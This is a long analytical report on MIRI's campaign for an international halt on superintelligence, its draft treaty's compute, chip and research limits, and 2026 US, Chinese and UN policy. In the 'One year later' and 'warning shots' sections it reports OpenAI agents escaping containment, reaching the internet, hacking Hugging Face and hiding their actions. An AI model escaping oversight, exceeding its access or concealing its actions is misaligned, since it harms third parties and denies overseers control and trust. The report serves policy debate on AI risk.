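### The book, September 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took the case to a general audience. Its central claim, which MIRI (2025) repeated in a fundraising appeal that December, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book therefore calls for governments to stop everyone, including careful developers, from building one. In a post published the same month as the book, MIRI (2025) considered allowing a single project under tight international control, with all other development banned, and thought the most likely outcome by far was still that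 everyone dies.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking, though MIRI conceded that it did not know how much of this would lead to action. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with more for outreach ($3.2 million) than for research ($2.3 million). Most of the research money was for work on governance, and only a small amount of technical alignment research remained. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years fell short of its $6 million target, bringing in just over $1.8 million along with all the available matching funds.

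### One year later

In their anniversary retrospective, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that the past year's events had made their subject much less hypothetical. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack about as well as a nation state. In May AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and they soon got onto the internet. By July they were hacking other companies.

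The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that about 700 OpenAI agents broke into it and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Soares told an interviewer that the incident gave him hope because it demonstrated parts of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. But it also fits the view of critics who expected visible, survivable failures to come first, so it doesn't settle which side is right about what happens after that.

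Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the month of the anniversary and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the decade ends. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Soares had advised him to consider organising his co-workers instead. Soares later said he was very glad that Coxon had ignored him. Gioino notes that Soares's warnings have reached a wider audience since the resignation.

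Soares remained as worried as before. He told the same interviewer that humanity more likely than not had less than a decade left. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), he called death for everyone the "most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with current techniques, which is slightly less absolute than the book's wording. He also noted that the weaker view that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction had become mainstream among AI researchers.

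### Did the warnings start the race?

Some of the harshest criticism of MIRI concerns what it did before it asked for a ban. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to their first major backer, Peter Thiel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped start. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

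Some critics think MIRI and its allies are now repeating the mistake with governments. They expect that if officials come to believe AI will determine humanity's future, those officials will develop it for the military, as the critics say the United States has done with every important new technology for a century. The critics also doubt that people would use extra time wisely. One reply is that the time is mainly for technical work, which accumulates even when institutions don't improve.

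Nobody can say how much later the race would have started without Yudkowsky, since DeepMind might well have found another investor. The argument about governments is more worrying, because MIRI needs officials to believe both that superintelligence would be extremely powerful and that no one could control it. An official who believes only the first has a reason to race, and MIRI's own governance researchers think the United States may well try to. But MIRI could hardly prevent this by staying quiet, now that AI companies advertise superintelligence as their goal.

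### Does the language drive allies away?

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy stated its objective as "shut it down". MIRI observed that policymakers mostly seek compromise, but it believed that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster. If that is true, a compromise that lets the laboratories keep running would not make people safe, even if it had more political support.

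Some sympathetic readers thought the TIME article's tone was unprofessional. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* objected that it effectively relied on a very fast jump in AI capability, and would have been less critical of a claim that the risks are very large and survival is uncertain. *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, went further, describing them as "persistently unable to update their priors". *Contra Collier on IABIED* called that review disappointing and favored those by Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford, saying they challenged the book without losing track of the big picture.

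Collier is right that the authors' view of alignment has barely changed since 2022, but that is a fault only if the evidence should have changed it. They did change their minds about governments within about a year.

The strong language didn't stop the message from spreading. People who studied how the TIME article affected readers thought the results were fairly good, and the book won endorsements from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. The language probably does more to reduce support from other pessimists. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% has ample reason to want a halt but can't honestly sign a statement that everyone will die.

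### Did MIRI give up on research too soon?

One MIRI staff member dissented when it announced the new strategy. The dissenter supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI was best at research in the longer run, and wanted more of that research aimed at safety standards, government scientists and decision-makers at AI labs. They thought substantial regulation was unlikely within one to three years. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would fail at politics and only discourage people from technical work.

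Other pessimists have debated whether alignment research would succeed even with a century to do it. One guessed that he would have about a 25% chance of success if he could build the field slowly and shape its culture. Another was more encouraged by the past ten years and said the problem was a lack of time and money. He estimated that twenty years of spending on AI safety, both technical and political, added up to less than the annual budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion.

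If he is right, MIRI may have undervalued research, but the case for a halt is also stronger, because researchers would use the time well. The dissenter's argument is harder to answer, because governments need technical standards whether or not they agree to a halt, and few groups outside the companies can write them. MIRI's governance team did continue some of this work.

### Others who moved

Other pessimists and AI companies also changed position between 2022 and 2026, some of them more than once.

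- **After September 2025:** The author of *Today might be my last birthday*, who had once thought governments too irrational to intervene, came to believe that the United States and China could stop the race together.
- **By 2026:** Anthropic had made its policy on scaling up AI safely substantially less strict, according to *Have we already lost?* (2026).
- **June 2026:** Anthropic supported giving the world a way to slow frontier development or pause it for a while, a statement that MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) urged readers to follow up with their political representatives.
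- **September 2026:** Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, as Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, reported with some scorn.
- **Autumn 2026:** More than a thousand AI company employees joined chief executives in calling for a potential slowdown across the industry, according to MIRI.
- **November 2026:** The AI Futures Project, which had proposed a slow supervised advance in July, wanted an industry-wide pause to come first.

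## What would an international halt contain?

MIRI's governance researchers drafted an agreement for a halt in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop the development of more capable general AI. The halt could last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign, and they call their numbers best guesses.

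Governments would limit training runs, chips and research together, because a limit on only one would be fairly easy to get around.

### Limits on training

The draft would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which depends on how many chips the developers use, how fast the chips are and how long they run. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval, and anyone could do a smaller run without reporting it. Governments can't recall models that developers have already released for download, so people could keep using older models of any size, but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

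The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and a large run in 2025 took about 500 times as many.

A training run in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developers would show the coalition's technical staff all their code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The staff could examine the model during training and pause the run if they found worrying abilities. They could also grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

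MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and afterwards may be too late. It therefore proposes limiting the number of operations used in training, which developers can estimate in advance and outsiders can check. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to make a superintelligence, and MIRI admits it is gambling that its limit of 10²⁴ is too few with the methods available when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, when the driver should brake. That is a good argument for a low limit, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ is low enough.

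### Limits on chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered site that inspectors can visit. MIRI's *Summary* notes that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models. A later post, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), adds a limit on a cluster's total memory.

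The number sixteen makes sense alongside the ceiling on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses half of that capacity, sixteen of them manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At this rate, 10²⁴ operations take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, large by 2025 standards, would take about 2,000 years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 10²⁴ operations because they assume that developers would use a less precise number format that doubles the speed. By either estimate, someone with sixteen unregistered chips could do 10²² operations in a week or two but would need years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling.

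Governments would look for the largest sites first. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of power, and intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth as large. Sales records would help them find smaller ones, since most AI chips pass through very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

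Clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and MIRI concedes that clusters as small as sixteen probably can't be monitored reliably. The draft's main text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster over the limit, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest, which is more believable.

### How better methods erode the limits

A limit on operations gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this improvement at about sixfold a year. The ceiling is 500 times lower than a large 2025 run, so at their rate the gap closes after t years, where

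6ᵗ = 500, and so t = ln 500 / ln 6 ≈ 3.5

After three and a half years, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model about as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025. After about six years, so would a run of 10²² operations, which requires no permission. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

The yearly rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of 3-fold. A month later, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for recent models. He expected about 20-fold over the following year, but thought anything from 2-fold to 200-fold was plausible. A commenter on the post thought the estimate was too high.

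| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ operations match a large 2025 run | Years until 10²² operations do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 20 times | 2.1 | 3.6 |

These dates assume that research continues at its old speed, so they show what would happen if governments limited chips but not research. Much of the gain may also come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Inspectors would therefore have to police data too, and the draft's controls do cover selecting and generating it.

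The limits might already be too loose. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation, but since June it had recommended 10²⁵.

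backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power, including Plan A. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's very strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. The MIRI draft is less exposed than most because its ceiling is a hundred times lower than that. But at sixfold a year a hundredfold gap closes in about 2.6 years, and Scher and colleagues chose the ceiling with the methods of 2025 in mind.

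One alternative is to limit pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to pace development, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers the idea for Anthropic. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss wouldn't weaken as pretraining methods improve. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it would miss much of what makes recent models capable.

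The draft's permission to keep running existing models probably holds up less well now than its ceiling does. In August 2025 these models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive inspection. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was estimating that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Governments starting a halt now would probably have to restrict, or at least closely monitor, what people do with the best existing models.

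### Restrictions on research

The draft would restrict research into better ways of training general AI, ways of training it outside registered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which projects may continue under monitoring and which to ban. Members would not let anyone fund, teach, publish or host banned projects. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

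Governments have used similar measures to control weapons knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. After the Cold War, an international centre kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills. MIRI likewise proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer work.

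Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. That seems feasible for a few thousand people, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. One reader commented on MIRI's post about the thresholds that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ operations, or about 27 hours on a single H100. Nobody could realistically enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that would not depend on enforcing it.

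Other pessimists welcomed the attempt to ban this research but said that nobody had properly defined it. The draft names broad categories and leaves a committee to set the boundary. One of its authors replied that they had no good answers yet about the details and might spend the next couple of months on them. One reason to avoid a fixed list is that researchers could look for a new route to superintelligence just outside it. But a vague ban is hard on the people it covers, because the head of the technical body could move the boundary overnight for up to thirty days, and MIRI wants researchers who cross it to risk arrest, even if they have moved to a country outside the agreement.

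The monitoring could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to align a superintelligence, one to ten people might end up controlling it.

Some pessimists who would rather advance slowly think the ban would damage alignment research too much. Researchers learn from experiments on capable models and increasingly use AI as an assistant, so they may make much less progress in a year without better models than in a year with them. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level AIs may not be able to solve the hard problems quickly, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust. They call reliance on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble".

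A defender of the draft suggested that if safety researchers needed a large experiment, independent experts could review the request and the coalition could then supply the computing power. The draft allows this because the technical body can grant exceptions. But the United States or China could veto an exception, and either might well do so, because people could use what they learned about aligning a capable model to build one.

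### Who checks, and when the halt ends

The United States and China would do most of the checking themselves. Each would use its own satellites, spies and inspectors, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both of them. An earlier draft, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, relied on a more powerful central authority. The newer arrangement requires less trust, because neither government has to believe what the other or an international agency tells it. Whistleblowers who reported hidden chips or secret research could get asylum abroad.

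An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on decisions, so either country could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, but only after the council had approved the inspection. If the inspection was vetoed, the suspicious government would have to rely on its own intelligence, and on sanctions or force if it felt sure enough.

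The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the halt, such as an alignment field that has solved related problems for years and broad agreement that its methods work, but they leave the details open. Some critics agree that the halt might need to last decades, but they don't think this is certain, and they complain that the draft has no clear exit. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so they would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten later.

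Leaders might find it hard to shorten the halt. To do so, the council would have to amend the agreement unanimously, so either government could prolong the halt by refusing. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible way to reach this agreement in stages, since they don't expect anyone to sign all of it at once. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration that neither country will be first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. The two governments would then set up secure lines between officials, tell each other about large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before bringing the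 full agreement into force. Arms control has often developed like this, but it tends to take years. If the forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will be built in 2027 are right, the two governments would have to go through these stages very fast or skip some.

### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to stop outsiders too.

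The coalition would first offer countries incentives to join. Members could buy AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision, and MIRI suggests that rich members help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders couldn't buy the chips or the machines that make them, and members could refuse to import their AI services. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. If these countries still didn't join, the coalition could turn to sanctions and visa bans. A proposal by eva b, also on LessWrong, is meant to complement controls like MIRI's. Under it, middle powers would use trade restrictions to press other countries, including superpowers, to adopt such controls.

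MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden weapons. These examples are not very reassuring, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty may still have made the world much safer from nuclear war despite these four failures, but MIRI says a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

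That is why MIRI's proposals ultimately rely on force. In TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky called for air strikes on rogue data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. The draft is much more careful. It would let a member sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities only as a last resort, and only with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and spare civilians where practical. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

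These restraints are real, but they have gaps. A member could attack on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could presumably block any finding against itself. Under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits also counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company outside the coalition that spent two million dollars training an ordinary translation model could therefore be classed as attempting to build superintelligence. The proportionality requirement ought to protect the company from being bombed, but the attacker would be the first to decide what is proportionate.

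Scher and colleagues argue that it is better to state the threat in the treaty than to leave it implied, as many treaties do, because governments then know what to expect and the text can set limits. They also appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. That argument is weak, because the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one. The moral case is better, because even though people in the target country never agreed to the coalition's rules, their country would be risking the lives of people everywhere else without their consent.

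The strength of the case for an air strike depends on how dangerous the target is. Suppose a strike carries a 1% risk of starting a war that kills 2 billion people, which is 20 million deaths on average. With about 8 billion people alive, the strike saves lives on average only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky would think that destroying a project on the verge of superintelligence lowers the risk by well over that amount.

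But Scher and colleagues set the ceiling well below the level they consider dangerous, so stopping one run slightly above it might lower the risk by far less than 0.25 points. The main reason to attack such a run would have to be to deter later violations. If the violator were a nuclear power, the risk of war would also be much higher than 1%, which would make the threat of an attack harder to believe.

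## Can governments be brought to agree to a halt?

MIRI's draft agreement would take effect only if the United States and China both signed it, and pessimists disagree sharply about whether they ever would. Many are like Ben, the invented pessimist who took a lab job because he doubted that campaigning would achieve much. They would welcome a halt, but they don't expect governments to agree to one and won't spend their careers campaigning for it.

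### Why many expect a refusal

An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance replied. His reason was that China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both gain from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

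Inspection could ease that fear. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to data centres and staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. But inspection doesn't help if a government would rather win than slow down. In late September 2026, just after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that he did not want to cooperate on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). China is behind and would lose less from a slowdown, so its calls for restraint are weaker evidence of real worry than the same calls would be from the country in the lead.

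Companies also stand to lose a great deal. Under MIRI's terms, they could not train models nearly as capable as those they already sell. The American government may come to share their interest, because senior officials have discussed taking equity stakes in the major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the government owned shares, it would lose money from a halt, though it would also have more control over the companies.

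Governments also lack an agreed sign of danger from AI, whereas Hiroshima left no doubt that atomic bombs worked. Ministers have no measurement to show them that the next AI model is the one that could take over, and an official who doesn't want to act can usually attribute an incident to a security lapse. Trump has compared the warnings to what he calls the hoaxes of global warming and Russian interference.

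The last worry is that an adviser who asks for a worldwide shutdown and gets nothing may lose credibility, so that officials no longer listen when the adviser proposes something smaller, such as mandatory incident reports. Washington can have little tolerance for ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, suggested that talks with China should aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI and place "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the talks too much like arms control. Analysts who think modest constraints ask for too much are unlikely to recommend a halt.

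One pessimist who has given up on a pause would rather help technical researchers cut the risk from about 70% to about 35%. A supporter of a halt answered that this is a poor choice if getting from 35% to 5% is easier, and that anyone who thinks only a long pause will work might as well try for one. The pessimist accepted this reasoning but did not share the supporter's confidence.

### Does it help to ask for less?

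Soares thinks advocates often make a halt look unreasonable by the way they ask for it. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argued that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so mentioning extinction apologetically invites them to find the idea shameful. He thinks they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker plainly presents it as a grave worry that many experts share. In his experience, officials respond well to this plainness.

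MIRI's reception in Congress is some support for Soares, but officials who agree to meet MIRI aren't typical, and they risk little by listening. September 2026 was a harder test. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic was very candid, and the heads of several of the largest AI companies then called for a slower pace. Trump responded on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported. Candour seems to have helped persuade people inside the industry, but not Trump, whose signature a treaty needs most.

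Some supporters of a shutdown argue instead that it is not much harder to achieve politically than a slow, supervised advance such as Plan A. Nobody expects governments to adopt either plan all at once. Both begin with officials talking, exchanging information, counting chips, letting inspectors in and capping training runs. A halt then takes perhaps two or three more steps. If governments never get as far as Plan A, both plans fail, so that possibility is no reason to prefer Plan A.

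This is largely right about the early steps, but the later ones may not be small. Under a slow advance, companies can keep selling better models and presidents can keep promising to win, while a halt would end both. However, one supporter of Plan A concedes that a shutdown might be more popular with people who dislike AI, because Plan A would let it automate much of the economy first.

Whether to ask for a slowdown or a halt first depends on how much a slowdown would improve the chance of survival, as an invented example shows. Suppose that asking for a slowdown first gives a 10% chance of at least a slowdown deal, and that governments which reach one have a 40% chance of going on to a halt. Asking for a halt from the start alienates some officials, so the chance of at least a slowdown deal falls to 7%. But it also prepares people for the later steps, so the chance of going on from there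 to a halt rises to 60%. As before, a halt adds 65 percentage points to the chance of survival.

| | Ask for a slowdown first | Ask for a halt from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Chance of a slowdown and no halt | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Gain in survival if a slowdown adds 35 points | 4.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Gain in survival if a slowdown adds 5 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

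A pessimist who thinks a slowdown would help a lot should therefore care about keeping officials' goodwill. MIRI's position is roughly that a slowdown would barely help, so it has much less to lose by asking for a full halt.

One campaigner thinks advocates can widen the range of respectable opinion either by staying slightly outside it and choosing carefully which issues to contest, or by making bold claims with complete conviction. The campaigner thinks that mixing the two fails, and that the bold approach needs speakers with big reputations, such as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. If both approaches work, some pessimists could ask for a halt while others ask for audits. But officials might treat them all as one movement, and then the bold advocates' failures would hurt the cautious ones.

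### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample but is wider for each party, so the Republican majority isn't certain.

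The poll also casts some doubt on the idea that rivalry with China makes restraint unpopular. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. When Fox News asked registered voters to choose between the two aims in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

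None of this shows support for a treaty. People can think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, like the Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, and they may want retraining or a ban on driverless lorries. "Careful" is also an easy word to agree with. A poll about a halt would have to mention the drawbacks, such as foreign inspectors in American data centres and decades without better models. Support would probably be lower, though it might still be a majority.

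Voters also have no obvious way to turn this opinion into policy. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better and 21% the Republicans. Politicians who wanted a halt could find voters who agree, but the others would not yet have much reason to fear losing votes over it.

Opinion may also be growing more partisan. In a poll YouGov (2026) ran from 29 May to 1 June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. The gap in the September poll was 22 points. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain part of the change, but Trump had spent September attacking the idea of a slowdown.

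### What governments said and did in 2026

The American government took its strongest action in June. Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests and early government access to frontier models. He had recently postponed the order indefinitely after the investor David Sacks and others objected. Mowshowitz had called American AI policy "maximally ad hoc" in *AI #170*. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

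Even a government that dislikes regulation can evidently take a frontier model off the market without a new law, which removes one reason to think a halt is impossible. But this withdrawal lasted 19 days and applied to one company, and withdrawing a model doesn't stop anyone from training the next one. Brookings considers the "Mythos–Fable debacle", named after Anthropic's models, a setback to stable governance. A treaty partner needs to know what Washington will do next year, and sudden orders reversed within three weeks don't help.

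In September the subject dominated the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, lists the week's events. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed all this but also wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.

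The speeches show that heads of government can now talk openly about losing control of AI, which few pessimists expected in 2022. But the 22 countries are only about a ninth of the UN's members, nearly every AI company would endorse the aim of keeping AI under human control, and nobody promised to stop training AI systems. Aguirre's demands are more practical in one way, because any country can bar a company that breaks its rules from its market without waiting for the United States or China. This gives middle-sized countries some leverage, although companies might leave the smaller markets.

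In his UN speech, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI*, 2026). He added that American documents would now call the technology "super intelligence" and that he would encourage it (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed within days to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary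 Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also described the latest limits on China's access to chips in that interview.

The military agreement extends a November 2024 agreement about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had proposed building on. The safety channel resembles the secure lines between officials that MIRI's draft includes in its early stages. So the two governments have made some progress toward what supporters of a halt want. But they took two years to extend the agreement from nuclear weapons to other military operations, and they have not yet limited any AI training.

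Chinese officials have used stronger language about the danger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it safer for Chinese officials to raise the subject, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

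China could certainly impose rules on its own companies. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) note that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. This record is only modest evidence about a halt, because a halt would have to slow innovation dramatically.

Britain has proposed something more formal. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This would at least give governments a date and a text to argue about. But a country could sign up to those four headings and still let its companies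 train AI at full speed, and on the shortest forecasts a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in 2027.

In his most recent statements, Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He wrote on 28 November that "Super Intelligence will always win out over Artificial Intelligence", and he considers "Artificial Intelligence" the less accurate name (Trump, 2026). *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026) reported his declaration on 6 November, but he was not announcing a wish to build machines that surpass humans at nearly everything. His other statements do make clear that he opposes slowing down. The new name may cause trouble for campaigners, because an official who has adopted it could take "ban superintelligence" to mean a ban on all AI.

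### Did warning shots change policy?

Many people who doubt that arguments will persuade governments to act expect them to act after a warning shot, an AI incident that is survivable but serious enough to change public or official opinion. Several occurred in the spring and summer of 2026, including Mythos's hacking abilities, which were more a demonstration of danger than an accident, and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

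American opinion about the pace of AI barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% on 17–23 February, before the incidents, and the Associated Press and NORC put it at 64% in September. Pew's figures include 16% who were not sure. Among people who gave a view, the share was 75% in February and about 65% in September. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a surge. Most people already thought AI was advancing too fast, so the incidents may instead have strengthened their feelings about it, which these questions would not detect.

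Officials and experts reacted more. The UN's scientific panel on AI cited the Hugging Face break-in when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". When the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to create more time for safety work, it pointed to models that had escaped and hacked third parties. About 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced it with the line "After the warning shots come the pleas".

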